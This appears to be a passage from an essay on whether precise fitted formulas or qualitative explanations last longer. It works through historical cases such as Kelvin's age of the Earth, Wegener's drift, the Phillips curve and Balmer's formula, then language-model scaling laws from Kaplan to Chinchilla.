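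A standard way to score a forecast is to compare p, the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with b, the probability the baseline gave to it. The forecaster's gain is log₂(p/b) bits. The gain is one bit if the forecaster gave the outcome twice the baseline's probability, and negative if the baseline gave it a higher probability. The expected gain is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, assuming here that the forecasters' probabilities are right.

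| Claim | Gain if true | Gain if false | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls | log₂(0.99/0.95) = 0.06 | log₂(0.01/0.05) = −2.32 | 0.99 × 0.06 − 0.01 × 2.32 = 0.04 bits |
| Loss falls by 5 to 6 percent | log₂(0.60/0.05) = 3.58 | log₂(0.40/0.95) = −1.25 | 0.60 × 3.58 − 0.40 × 1.25 = 1.65 bits |

The precise claim is wrong 40 times as often as the vague one, but it still provides about 46 times as much information. If the precise claim held for only one new model and the forecaster then dropped it, the vague claim would have to hold for about 46 models to provide as much information.

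If a change of architecture makes the precise claim less reliable but the forecaster still gives it 60 percent, the average gain is 3.58q − 1.25(1 − q) bits, where q is the frequency with which the claim comes true. This falls to the vague claim's 0.04 bits when q is about 27 percent, less than half the stated probability. Below about 26 percent, the forecaster does worse than someone with no theory. A forecaster who lowers the stated probability to match q keeps the advantage over the vague claim until q falls to about 10.5 percent, roughly twice the baseline.

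Forecasters have much less room for error on the vague claim, because they gain very little when it comes true and lose a lot in the rare cases when it doesn't. A forecaster who gives it a 99 percent chance does worse than the baseline if claims like it come true less than 97.5 percent of the time.

These results depend heavily on the baseline, because a precise prediction adds little if people would have expected the same number without the theory. If loss had fallen by 5 to 6 percent in half of all similar cases, anyone could have given the precise claim a probability of 50 percent. The expected gain from raising that to 60 percent would be only 0.03 bits, slightly less than the vague claim provides.

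### When the mechanism is wrong

The main objection to the argument is that interesting qualitative explanations usually aren't weak claims. The account of the car detector rules out nearly every other way of detecting cars, so by Popper's reasoning it was improbable in advance and could have been wrong in many ways. Meehl also thought qualitative work could have plenty of content. He expected psychodynamics to be among the traditions of clinical psychology that would last another 50 or 100 years, and he trusted Freud's clinical observations more than most people's significance tests.

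A number can be nearly right, but an account that names the wrong mechanism can fail completely. If the true exponent in the previous section's curve, 1.5 + 20/√N, is 0.48 instead of 0.5, the curve still gives losses within 6 percent of the true ones for networks with from 100 million to 6,400 million weights. But if a neuron thought to detect cars by their wheels and windows turns out to respond to roads instead, the account of how it works fails completely, and at best researchers will keep the name "car detector". A curve fitted to the same network's accuracy would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the mechanism. Similarly, physicists who replaced Newton's particle theory of light with a wave theory could keep his measurements of coloured rings, and only had to multiply his numbers by four.

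Duhem would have agreed with much of this objection. He used the history of science to argue against theories that try to explain phenomena and in favour of theories that classify them (Liston 2017, *Duhem*). His example of a lasting truth, that the sun rises in the east, describes a phenomenon without explaining it. So his argument supports modest descriptions much better than it supports accounts of circuits.

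A correct account of a mechanism does have one advantage over a fit, because it shows which conditions the result depends on. The equation for a plant's height doesn't show that it will fail in a flooded pot, but someone who knows that roots need air can predict the failure. Similarly, a researcher who knows that a circuit is made of attention heads can tell without an experiment that a network without attention won't contain it.

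## What episodes in the history of science show

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is probably the best-known calculation to fail because of a wrong mechanism. People often cite it as a case where broad geological reasoning beat false precision. Continental drift and the Phillips curve in economics have a similar reputation. Other episodes support the opposite view, including one in which a formula has outlasted two accounts of the atom.

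### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated the Earth as a body of rock that had started out molten and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. In a cooling solid, the outer layer that has felt the cold grows thicker with time, so the temperature just below the surface rises less and less steeply with depth. Anyone who measures how steeply it rises today can therefore work out an age:

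t = T² / (π · κ · G²)

Here T is the temperature of the molten rock, G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. With T = 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, G = 1/50 of a degree per foot and κ = 400 square feet per year, the Earth's age comes out at about 98 million years. Kelvin admitted that "we are very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures, and allowed anything from 20 to 400 million years. By 1897 he had narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million years and thought the true age was closer to 20 million.

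Many geologists thought the Earth's history required far more time than Kelvin allowed. When Kelvin asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted ten billion years, Ramsay said yes. The modern estimate of the Earth's age is about 4.5 billion years, which is 46 times Kelvin's best estimate of 1862 and 11 times his upper limit.

*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) shows that adding heat from radioactivity inside the Earth to Kelvin's calculation barely changes the result. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, and that layer holds about 5 percent of the mantle. Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity therefore doesn't explain his error, though it is usually given as the reason. Better measurements wouldn't have corrected the error either, since the same calculation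 with today's best values gives 24 to 96 million years.

Kelvin wrongly assumed that the Earth's interior is rigid, so that heat can leave it only by conduction. John Perry, his former assistant, pointed this out in *Nature* in 1895. If the deep interior flows, even very slowly, it carries heat upwards and keeps the crust hot from below, so the temperature gradient stays steep for much longer. Perry calculated that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed fluid, the measured gradient would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Kelvin's range of 20 to 400 million years allowed for errors in his inputs but not for heat carried by this flow.

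Kelvin's age for the Earth also seemed to have independent support, because it agreed well with his calculation that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years. He didn't know about nuclear fusion, so that calculation was wrong too, but for a different reason. Levins's worry about models that agree by accident applies here too.

The qualitative side was only partly right. The Earth is much older than Kelvin said, as the geologists argued, but early in the century most of them had also held that its age was unlimited. In *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), Kelvin accused them of assuming that the crust had stayed much as it is for "millions of millions of years". He was right that the Earth has a finite age which physics can help to determine, and geologists had accepted this by 1900. According to American Scientist, the figures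 that geologists of the time did produce were as wrong as Kelvin's and often worse. The claims that lasted, that the Earth is older than Kelvin thought and that it is not infinitely old, are both fairly weak. The bolder qualitative claims, Kelvin's that the interior is rigid and the geologists' that the Earth had no beginning, both failed.

### Wegener's continents

Perry's argument could also have helped the theory of continental drift. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart, citing matching fossils, rock layers and mountain belts on opposite sides of the oceans. For decades, geologists objected partly because they thought the Earth's interior was too stiff for continents to move.

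In the third edition of his book, Wegener (1922) also calculated how fast the continents were moving by dividing the distance between two coasts by the time since they separated. The southern tip of Greenland is 1,780 kilometres from Scotland. Wegener thought they had separated during the ice ages, partly because the debris left by the European and North American ice sheets lined up when he put the continents together. He therefore dated the separation to 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which gave a speed of 18 to 36 metres a year. For Buenos Aires and Cape Town, he divided 6,220 kilometres by 25 million years and got about 0.2 metres a year. He warned that many of these figures would probably need large corrections.

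A drift of 20 metres a year should be easy to detect, and Wegener thought surveyors had already detected it. Expeditions had measured the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Their results implied that Greenland had moved away from Europe by 420 metres in the first interval (9 metres a year) and 1,190 metres in the second (32 metres a year). The estimated errors were only 124 to 256 metres. F. Burmeister objected that with so few observations the real errors could be much larger. Wegener agreed that better measurements were needed but thought Burmeister had gone too far.

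Burmeister was right. The University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics*, a chapter of a geology textbook, puts Greenland's real rate of drift at about 2.5 centimetres a year, so it moved about 2 metres between 1823 and 1907. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland*, a note in a polar journal, quotes the director of the Danish Geodetic Survey, who said in 1937 that Wegener had overrated the accuracy of the old observations. The Survey had measured the longitude of the same pillar on Greenland's west coast in 1927 and 1936. At 20 metres a year the pillar would have moved 180 metres, but the surveyors found no such shift.

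Wegener's rate for Greenland was 700 to 1,400 times too high, and his rate for the South Atlantic was about six times too high. His distances were about right, and almost all the error came from his dates. Geologists now think Greenland began to separate from Europe about 55 million years ago.

He was also wrong about the mechanism. He suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents, but other scientists soon showed that these forces were far too weak. In plate tectonics, which replaced his theory in the 1960s, continents ride on plates that include the ocean floor, rather than ploughing through it as he imagined. His claims that the continents were once joined and have moved apart survive, along with much of the evidence for them. These claims contain no amounts, but they rule out a lot, including the view of most geologists in the 1920s that continents stay where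 they are.

Whether a theory counts as durable also depends on when one judges it. According to the US Geological Survey, continental drift was not accepted in Wegener's lifetime. A 1940 review of which theories had lasted would have listed it among the failures.

### The Phillips curve and Lucas's critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of unemployment and wages in Britain over nearly a century. For the years 1861 to 1913 he fitted the curve

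w = 9.638 · u^(−1.394) − 0.900

where u is the percentage of workers without a job and w is the percentage by which wages rise in a year. Wages rise by about 1.8 percent a year when unemployment is 2.5 percent, and don't rise at all when it is 5.5 percent. The points for 1948 to 1957 also lay close to this curve, although Phillips had fitted it to data from before the First World War. So the curve had passed a test on new data, after two world wars and a great deal of social change.

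Two years later, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for prices in the United States and called it a menu of choices. They estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6 percent, and that a country which wanted only 3 percent unemployment might have to accept inflation of 4 to 5 percent. They also warned that the curve could shift. For a while the curve seemed accurate. American unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969, while inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 percent. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5 percent and inflation was 9.1 percent.

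Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this kind of failure in the late 1960s. They argued that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, because employers and workers build the inflation they expect into wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, everyone expects 2 percent, and an economist who plots the data will find the line unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. On this line, unemployment is 6 percent when inflation is 2 percent, and 5 percent when inflation is 4 percent. A government that wants lower unemployment raises inflation to 4 percent and keeps it there. Unemployment falls to 5 percent at first, but returns to 6 percent once people expect the higher inflation. The line is now unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation, and the country has higher inflation with the same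 unemployment as before.

Robert Lucas turned this into a general argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. The constants in a fitted economic equation summarise how people behaved under the policies of the time. People choose their behaviour partly by anticipating policy, so a new policy changes the constants, and the equation cannot predict the policy's effects. In Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, even the slope depends on policy. If a government makes inflation erratic, sellers learn that a higher price usually means all prices are rising, and they stop producing more in response.

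This failure is worse than the failures of background invariance discussed earlier, in which something outside the equation changes. Inflation is one of the curve's own variables, and the curve stopped holding because governments tried to use it.

The episode gives only limited support to the view that broad accounts outlast numbers. The direction of the relationship between inflation and unemployment failed along with the constants, because both were high in the mid-1970s. A more careful statement survived, that unemployment tends to fall for a time when inflation is higher than people expected. Economists still argue about how strong this effect is. Lucas's critique contains no numbers and has lasted fifty years, but it is mainly a warning. An economist who accepts it still has to find out which constants will change and by how much.

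### Fresnel's equations and the ether

In nineteenth-century optics, a qualitative account failed and the equations survived. Augustin Fresnel, a French engineer, thought that light was a wave in the ether, an elastic medium that supposedly filled all space. In the early 1820s he derived equations for how much light a transparent surface reflects. Suppose that a ray hits a piece of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle r. Leaving aside signs, the height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the height of the incoming wave, is

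sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) for light that vibrates parallel to the surface

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) for light that vibrates at right angles to that

A light wave's energy is proportional to the square of its height. At 45 degrees on ordinary glass, r is about 28 degrees and the two fractions are 0.30 and 0.09, so the glass reflects about 9 percent of the energy of the first kind of light and less than 1 percent of the second. The glare from a window is therefore partly polarised.

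Stemeroff (2022), in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, explains that Fresnel needed two assumptions besides the known laws for the angles. Energy had to be conserved at the surface, and the wave's sideways displacement had to match on both sides of the surface. Fresnel took this displacement to be a displacement of the ether. Physicists today believe that no ether exists, and they derive the same equations from the behaviour of electric and magnetic fields.

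The ether appears on the most famous list of failed theories in the philosophy of science. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, was attacking the argument that a scientific theory which works well must be at least roughly true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. He named twelve theories that had once worked well but whose central terms, by present lights, refer to nothing:

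- in astronomy and mechanics, the crystal spheres that carried the planets, and circular inertia
- in medicine and biology, the bodily humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation
- in chemistry, phlogiston, which burning things supposedly gave off
- in the study of heat, caloric (heat as a fluid) and a rival theory of heat as vibration
- in electricity and optics, the effluvia thought to cause static electricity, and two ethers, one for electromagnetism and one for light
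- in geology, a catastrophic flood that covered the whole Earth

Laudan thought ether theories were as successful as any of their time. One of them predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd until an experiment found it. Atomic theory was right that atoms exist, but it was much less successful in the same period.

Most of the entries on Laudan's list are claims about what kinds of things exist or what drives a process, so they are qualitative in the sense used here. They also had plenty of content. The list is therefore strong evidence against any general rule that qualitative explanations last. It doesn't give a failure rate, though, because Laudan picked the theories as counterexamples.

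The philosopher John Worrall replied in 1989 with structural realism. He agreed that Fresnel was wrong about what light is, but argued that Fresnel was right about its structure, which James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory kept when it replaced Fresnel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall wanted to resolve a conflict between two good arguments. The success of science suggests that its theories are largely true, but the record of abandoned theories suggests that they aren't. Both arguments can be partly right if the equations carry over while the picture of the world changes. Duhem would probably have welcomed the example, since he trusted theories that classify more than theories that explain.

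Worrall's reply faces several objections. Wright (2017) argues in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus* that Maxwell and his followers never gave up the ether, and that physicists did so only after Einstein's work of 1905. Showing that the equations survived the loss of the ether therefore requires following them into modern physics, where they hold only under particular conditions. Very intense light, for example, can change how a material responds to it.

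Stemeroff's more basic objection is that two theories can share symbols without describing the same thing. Fresnel's equations cover what happens at the surface. To predict what an observer will see, a physicist must also say how light interacts with matter, and the equations for that did not carry over to Maxwell's theory. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who developed Fresnel's ideas on this, derived a formula in which a material always bends light of higher frequency more. But in 1862 Leroux found that iodine vapour bends red light more than blue. Maxwell's equation for light in matter has a different form from Cauchy's.

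Some of the structure survived and some didn't, and it is easy to say afterwards that the surviving part was what mattered. Stanford (2003) calls such replies Pyrrhic victories, because they identify the trustworthy parts of an old theory by checking which ones scientists kept. Lyons (2016) sets a fairer standard, which requires that the structure be identifiable and that it contributed substantially to the successful predictions.

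At least one physicist separated the structure from the mechanism decades before anyone could have known which parts of optics would last. *James MacCullagh's ether* (Darrigol, 2010) describes how the Irish mathematician stopped trying to build a mechanical model of the ether in the 1830s and used a more abstract method instead. He arrived at the structure that optics later shared with Maxwell's theory.

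Whether or not structural realism is right, the episode shows that qualitative claims don't always outlast quantitative ones. The claim that light is a wave in an elastic medium contains no numbers and is false, while engineers still use the reflection equations, which give exact amounts. This doesn't violate the rule of probability from the previous section, because the equations don't entail that there is an ether.

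### Balmer's formula

Fresnel at least had a mechanism in mind, even if it was the wrong one. Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had none. When hydrogen glows, it gives off light at only a few wavelengths, which appear as separate bright lines in a spectrum. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured the four visible ones with great care. In 1885 Balmer published a formula for them:

wavelength = B · m² / (m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6

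Balmer set the constant B in his formula at 364.56 nanometres. For hydrogen's red line, m = 3, and the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.208 nanometres, compared with Ångström's measurement of 656.210. The largest error among the four lines was about one part in 40,000.

Balmer then learned that astronomers had already measured more hydrogen lines, in violet and ultraviolet light, and his formula fitted these too, though less exactly. Johannes Rydberg soon put the formula into a more general form:

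1/wavelength = R · (1/n² − 1/m²)

Balmer's lines are the case n = 2. By 1908 experimenters had found lines for n = 1 in the ultraviolet and n = 3 in the infrared, where the formula predicted them.

Nobody could explain why the formula worked until 1913, when Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, each proportional to −1/n². When the electron drops to a lower level, the atom emits light that carries away the difference in energy. Bohr could calculate R from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, but with the values available his result was about 6 percent too low, so it predicted wavelengths far less accurately than the formula he was explaining.

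Bohr's explanation was still useful, because it identified the source of some extra lines in starlight. Astronomers had attributed these lines to hydrogen, although they fitted the formula only if n and m could be halves as well as whole numbers. Bohr said that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, for which R should be four times as large. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had neglected the slight motion of the nucleus, and that including it gave 4.0016 as well.

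Bohr's account then failed. In 1925 and 1926 physicists replaced his orbiting electrons with quantum mechanics, which has no such orbits but yields the same formula. The formula is only approximate, because each line is really a group of lines very close together, and predicting their exact positions takes further corrections. Physicists now put B at about 364.7 nanometres in a vacuum. That differs from Balmer's value by about one part in 2,500, mostly because he used wavelengths in air.

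Ångström published precise wavelengths of spectral lines in 1868, and Balmer published his formula for hydrogen's lines in 1885, decades before Bohr explained the formula in 1913. These dates are hard to reconcile with Olah and Jermyn's claim that spectral lines were a qualitative discovery that "only really became quantitative" with Bohr. Perhaps they mean that nobody could learn about atoms from the numbers until Bohr explained them. That would be a fair point, but it would mean that Bohr added a mechanism to existing quantitative work. He later said that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw Balmer's formula, so an unexplained fit led to a discovery about what kind of thing an atom is. This is nearly the reverse of the order that Olah and Jermyn recommend. Their larger point, that qualitative observation often comes before measurement, still holds for the discovery of the lines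 themselves.

### The Titius-Bode rule

It would be easy to conclude from Balmer's success that a simple formula which fits new cases must be onto something. Johann Titius published a similar-looking rule for the planets in 1766, and Johann Bode made it popular a few years later. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance |
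|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none (0.4 alone) | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius knew of six planets, with a gap at n = 3. When William Herschel discovered Uranus, its distance was within about 2 percent of the rule's prediction. This persuaded several astronomers to look for a planet in the gap, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi came across Ceres there, within about 1 percent of the predicted distance. Over the next few years astronomers found more small bodies in the same region, which turned out to hold a belt of asteroids instead of a planet. The rule was much less accurate for Neptune, giving a distance 29 percent too high. Urbain Le Verrier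 and John Couch Adams had both started from distances close to the rule's when they calculated where to look for Neptune, but Le Verrier's predicted position in the sky was still right to within a degree.

In 1801 the Titius-Bode rule was much like Balmer's formula in 1885. It was simple, nobody could explain it, and it had fitted cases that its author didn't know about. But the evidence for it was much weaker than it looked. The rule has three adjustable numbers (0.4, 0.3 and the factor of 2), makes an exception for Mercury, and had to leave one place empty, all to describe six planets. Balmer adjusted one constant, chose some small whole numbers, and matched four lines to within one part in 40,000, so an error of 2 percent would have discredited his formula.

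Orbital stability also provides a less interesting explanation for the rule's partial success. Planets that orbit too close together disturb each other, so the ones that remain tend to be spread out, each much further from the Sun than the last. In 1998 the astronomers Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems and kept only those whose planets were not too close together. Rules of the Titius-Bode type generally fitted these systems about as well as they fit the real solar system. So the qualitative regularity, that planets in stable systems are widely and fairly evenly spaced, still holds, even though the exact formula failed.

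### What the survivors had going for them

None of these six claims had a correct mechanism when it was first made. Fresnel relied on the ether, Wegener proposed forces that were too weak, and Balmer offered no mechanism, but their main claims survived. Knowing the mechanism was more useful for correcting claims and finding their limits than for predicting which ones would last. It let Perry explain why Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was too low, and it let Bohr identify which spectral lines belonged to helium.

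Success on new cases was not enough either. The Phillips curve passed a test on postwar data, and the Titius-Bode rule passed two. Balmer's formula differed because its tests were harder. They were numerous and exact, and some concerned series of lines in parts of the spectrum where nobody had yet looked. The postwar test of the Phillips curve covered ten years and didn't include the change that mattered most, a government trying to exploit the curve. Passing many tests of one kind may show nothing about how a claim will do on another kind.

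A claim is more likely to last in a useful form when its limits are known, because people stop applying it where it fails. Opticians use Fresnel's equations for ordinary light on smooth surfaces and other methods for powerful lasers. Kelvin's cooling calculation gave the wrong age for the Earth, but according to American Scientist, geophysicists apply his solution to the ocean floor, where it explains most of the measured depths. It fails for very young floor, where circulating sea water also carries heat away, and for floor older than about 80 or 90 million years. Geophysicists use the size of these failures to estimate how much water circulates and how thick the plates are.

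Whether a formula lasts also depends on what it describes. All hydrogen atoms of the same kind are identical, so a formula that fits one sample fits every other. The Titius-Bode rule was meant to apply only to our solar system, whose layout depends partly on accidents of its history.

### The theories nobody remembers

Six episodes can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. People remember these episodes because they make good stories, and choosing others would give a different impression. Laudan complained about histories that cover only past theories resembling the ones scientists hold today. Such histories make science look as if it had been heading toward today's theories all along.

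The problem is probably worse for qualitative accounts. Before plate tectonics, many geologists explained the matching fossils on either side of the Atlantic by land bridges that had since sunk into the sea. For decades this qualitative account had more supporters than Wegener's theory of continental drift, yet most people who have heard of Wegener have never heard of the land bridges. There may have been many such failed accounts, now forgotten, for every broad idea that turned out to be right. Failed formulas are forgotten too, and the Titius-Bode rule is unusual in being famous for its failure.

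Studying only the explanations that survived can be misleading. Suppose that scientists proposed 200 qualitative accounts and 20 fitted formulas, and that ten of each survived. A historian who studied only the survivors might conclude that the two kinds are equally durable, even though 50 percent of the formulas survived and only 5 percent of the qualitative accounts did.

Selection also affects which parts of a single theory people remember. Textbooks present Wegener as the man who said that the continents move, and many leave out his estimate of 36 metres a year. With Kelvin, most people remember his figure for the Earth's age and forget that he was right to insist the age was finite. A fairer test would use claims chosen without regard to how they turned out. A historian could, for instance, take every claim in one journal for 1880, sort the claims by type, and follow each one to the present.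 None of the episodes here comes from such a study.

### Atoms, economies and machines

Even a perfect record of how well claims about nature have held up would be an uncertain guide to machine learning, because engineers change the design of neural networks whenever they find a better one. The Earth lost heat in the same way before and after Perry published, and hydrogen does not change from year to year.

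The Phillips curve is the closest parallel of the six episodes, because people acted on the curve and so changed what it described. Developers who read that a certain kind of training is inefficient will stop using it, and the published curve will then describe networks that nobody builds. If they train networks to score well on some measurement of what happens inside, the measurement may no longer mean what it did. The parallel is imperfect, because governments exploited the Phillips curve without wanting it to break, whereas developers often study a regularity in order to beat it. Developers are also usually the ones who respond to the findings, while in Lucas's argument it is the people whom the equation describes.

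Lucas's remedy was to build models on whatever policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The equivalent for a designed system would be to look for facts that the designers can't choose. Steam engines provide an encouraging precedent. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a certain ideal one, whatever its design. He reasoned with the caloric theory of heat, which is on Laudan's list. Later physicists dropped caloric, kept the result and put it into numbers:

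maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side) / (temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 500 degrees Celsius and cooling water at 30 degrees give a maximum of about 61 percent. The earliest steam engines turned about 1 percent of the heat in their fuel into work, and good modern power stations manage more than 40 percent, so a curve fitted to the engines of 1800 would have been useless within a few decades. Carnot's limit applies to all of them, including types of engine that nobody had invented in his lifetime.

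## Fitted laws and trends in machine learning

Like someone fitting a curve to the steam engines of 1800, the researchers who fitted scaling laws to language models in 2020 could only measure the models of their time. Developers soon used these equations to decide how to spend large sums, which tested them harder than most fitted equations. Within two years, one important exponent turned out to be wrong, for reasons other than changes in the networks.

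### Dividing a budget between size and data

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, so

C = 6 · N · D

where C is the total computation, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. On a fixed budget, a model twice as large can read only half as much text, and the developer wants the split that gives the lowest loss.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. When only the number of weights, N, limited performance, loss fell as N^(−0.076), so doubling the size removed about 5 percent of it. They also concluded that the best N for a computation budget C is proportional to C^0.73. By this rule, a developer with 100 times the computation should build a model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. The big models of the next two years were trained on little text for their size. OpenAI's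 GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and estimated the best split in three ways. All three gave a much smaller exponent for model size.

| Study | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Growth in model and data for 100 times the computation |
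|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times and 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), three methods | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 8 to 10 times and 10 to 12 times |

They then tested the advice directly. Their model Chinchilla used about as much training computation as Gopher, but it had only 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It beat Gopher on nearly every task they compared. The comparison is fairly close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, since the two models had similar designs and were trained on text from the same collection.

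In both studies, a larger compute budget calls for a larger model and more text. That part of Kaplan's result held up, but the exponent did not. The form of the equations also changed a little. Hoffmann's equation includes a floor on loss. Kaplan's equations had none, so they implied that loss could approach zero, although Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would eventually have to level off.

### Where the wrong exponent came from

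Two studies from 2024 traced most of the disagreement to differences in method. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song pointed to how Kaplan's team counted weights. The team left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This hardly matters in a large model like GPT-3, where the embedding has about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion weights. But in a transformer with 8 layers, a width of 512 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embedding has about 26 million weights and the rest of the model has about 25 million.

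Leaving out the embedding therefore halves the small model's parameter count but barely changes the large model's. As models grow, the count without embeddings rises faster than the true total, which makes the exponent look larger than it is. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's equation to simulate an experiment with Kaplan's small models and counting method, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result by experiment, then removed the causes of its disagreement with Hoffmann's one at a time. The first cause was that Kaplan's team had also left out the computation in the network's last layer. The second was warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. At small budgets, warmup took up too much of each run, which hurt large models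 most because they trained for the fewest steps. This made the best model at a small budget look smaller than it should have, which again made the exponent too large. The third cause was that the optimiser's settings had not been adjusted to the size of the model. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

So this failure isn't evidence that rapid change makes precise claims obsolete. Kaplan's exponent described a narrow range of small models trained in a particular way, and it was already wrong for GPT-3 in the year it was published. Duhem's oxygen experiment is a fairly good comparison because the unstated conditions mattered from the start there too. Imprecise claims made with the same methods could also fail. Chinchilla refuted one of them, that most of any extra computation should go into a larger model.

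### Different constants, similar predictions

Hoffmann's third method fitted an equation to all the training runs at once:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the runs from the positions of the points in one of Hoffmann's published plots. Hoffmann's constants fitted these points badly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow, since margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team later explained that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

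The constants from the two fits look very different. Both fits can be applied to Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and a (model size) | 406 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and b (data) | 411 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
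| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The coefficient B is five times as large in the replication, yet the predictions differ by less than 2 percent. The larger coefficient and a larger exponent partly cancel, and the higher floor makes up most of the remaining difference. Either equation is therefore adequate for predicting Chinchilla's loss, but they divide that loss differently. With Hoffmann's constants, limited data adds twice as much to the loss as limited model size, while with Besiroglu's constants the two add nearly equal amounts.

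Minimising the loss for a fixed C gives a best model size proportional to C^(b/(a+b)), so the recommended size depends on the fitted exponents. At 100 times Chinchilla's computation, Hoffmann's published constants give about 260 billion weights and 38 trillion tokens, while Besiroglu's give about 770 billion weights and 13 trillion tokens. Rounding the exponents also changes the result. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that this method gave a best size of 40 billion weights at Gopher's budget, but the printed constants, with exponents rounded to two decimal places, give about 32 billion.

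The threefold disagreement about size has little effect on the loss. If Besiroglu's equation is right, a developer who followed Hoffmann's constants at the larger budget would get a loss of 1.891 instead of 1.886. Loss changes slowly near the best split, which also makes that split hard to locate from measurements of loss. Even so, with the right split the developer could have reached 1.891 using about two-thirds of the computation.

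The form of the equation held up in the replication, and so did the exponent of about one half for dividing the budget, which was re-estimated at 0.51. The coefficients and the equation's exponent for data did not. The old constants were good enough, in Duhem's sense, for predicting loss near the sizes already tested, but not for choosing the size of a much larger model.

Developers have since moved away from 20 tokens per weight for a different reason. Hoffmann's rule minimises the computation used in training, but a smaller model needs less computation every time someone uses it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data as the rule recommends, to save computation during reinforcement learning and later use. This doesn't contradict the law, and developers can use its equation to work out how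 much the smaller model size increases the loss.

### Changing the architecture and the data

A scaling law fitted to one kind of network may not hold for another. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including the standard transformer, an early mixture of experts and convolutional networks, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. Larger versions generally did better, but designs improved at different rates, so the best design at one size was not always the best at another. The standard transformer scaled best overall, although it did not perform best at every compute budget.

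Several of the architectures in Tay's study are now mainly of historical interest, but the study still shows that exponents can depend on architecture. The direction of the trend stayed the same when the architecture changed, but the exponent and the ranking of architectures did not.

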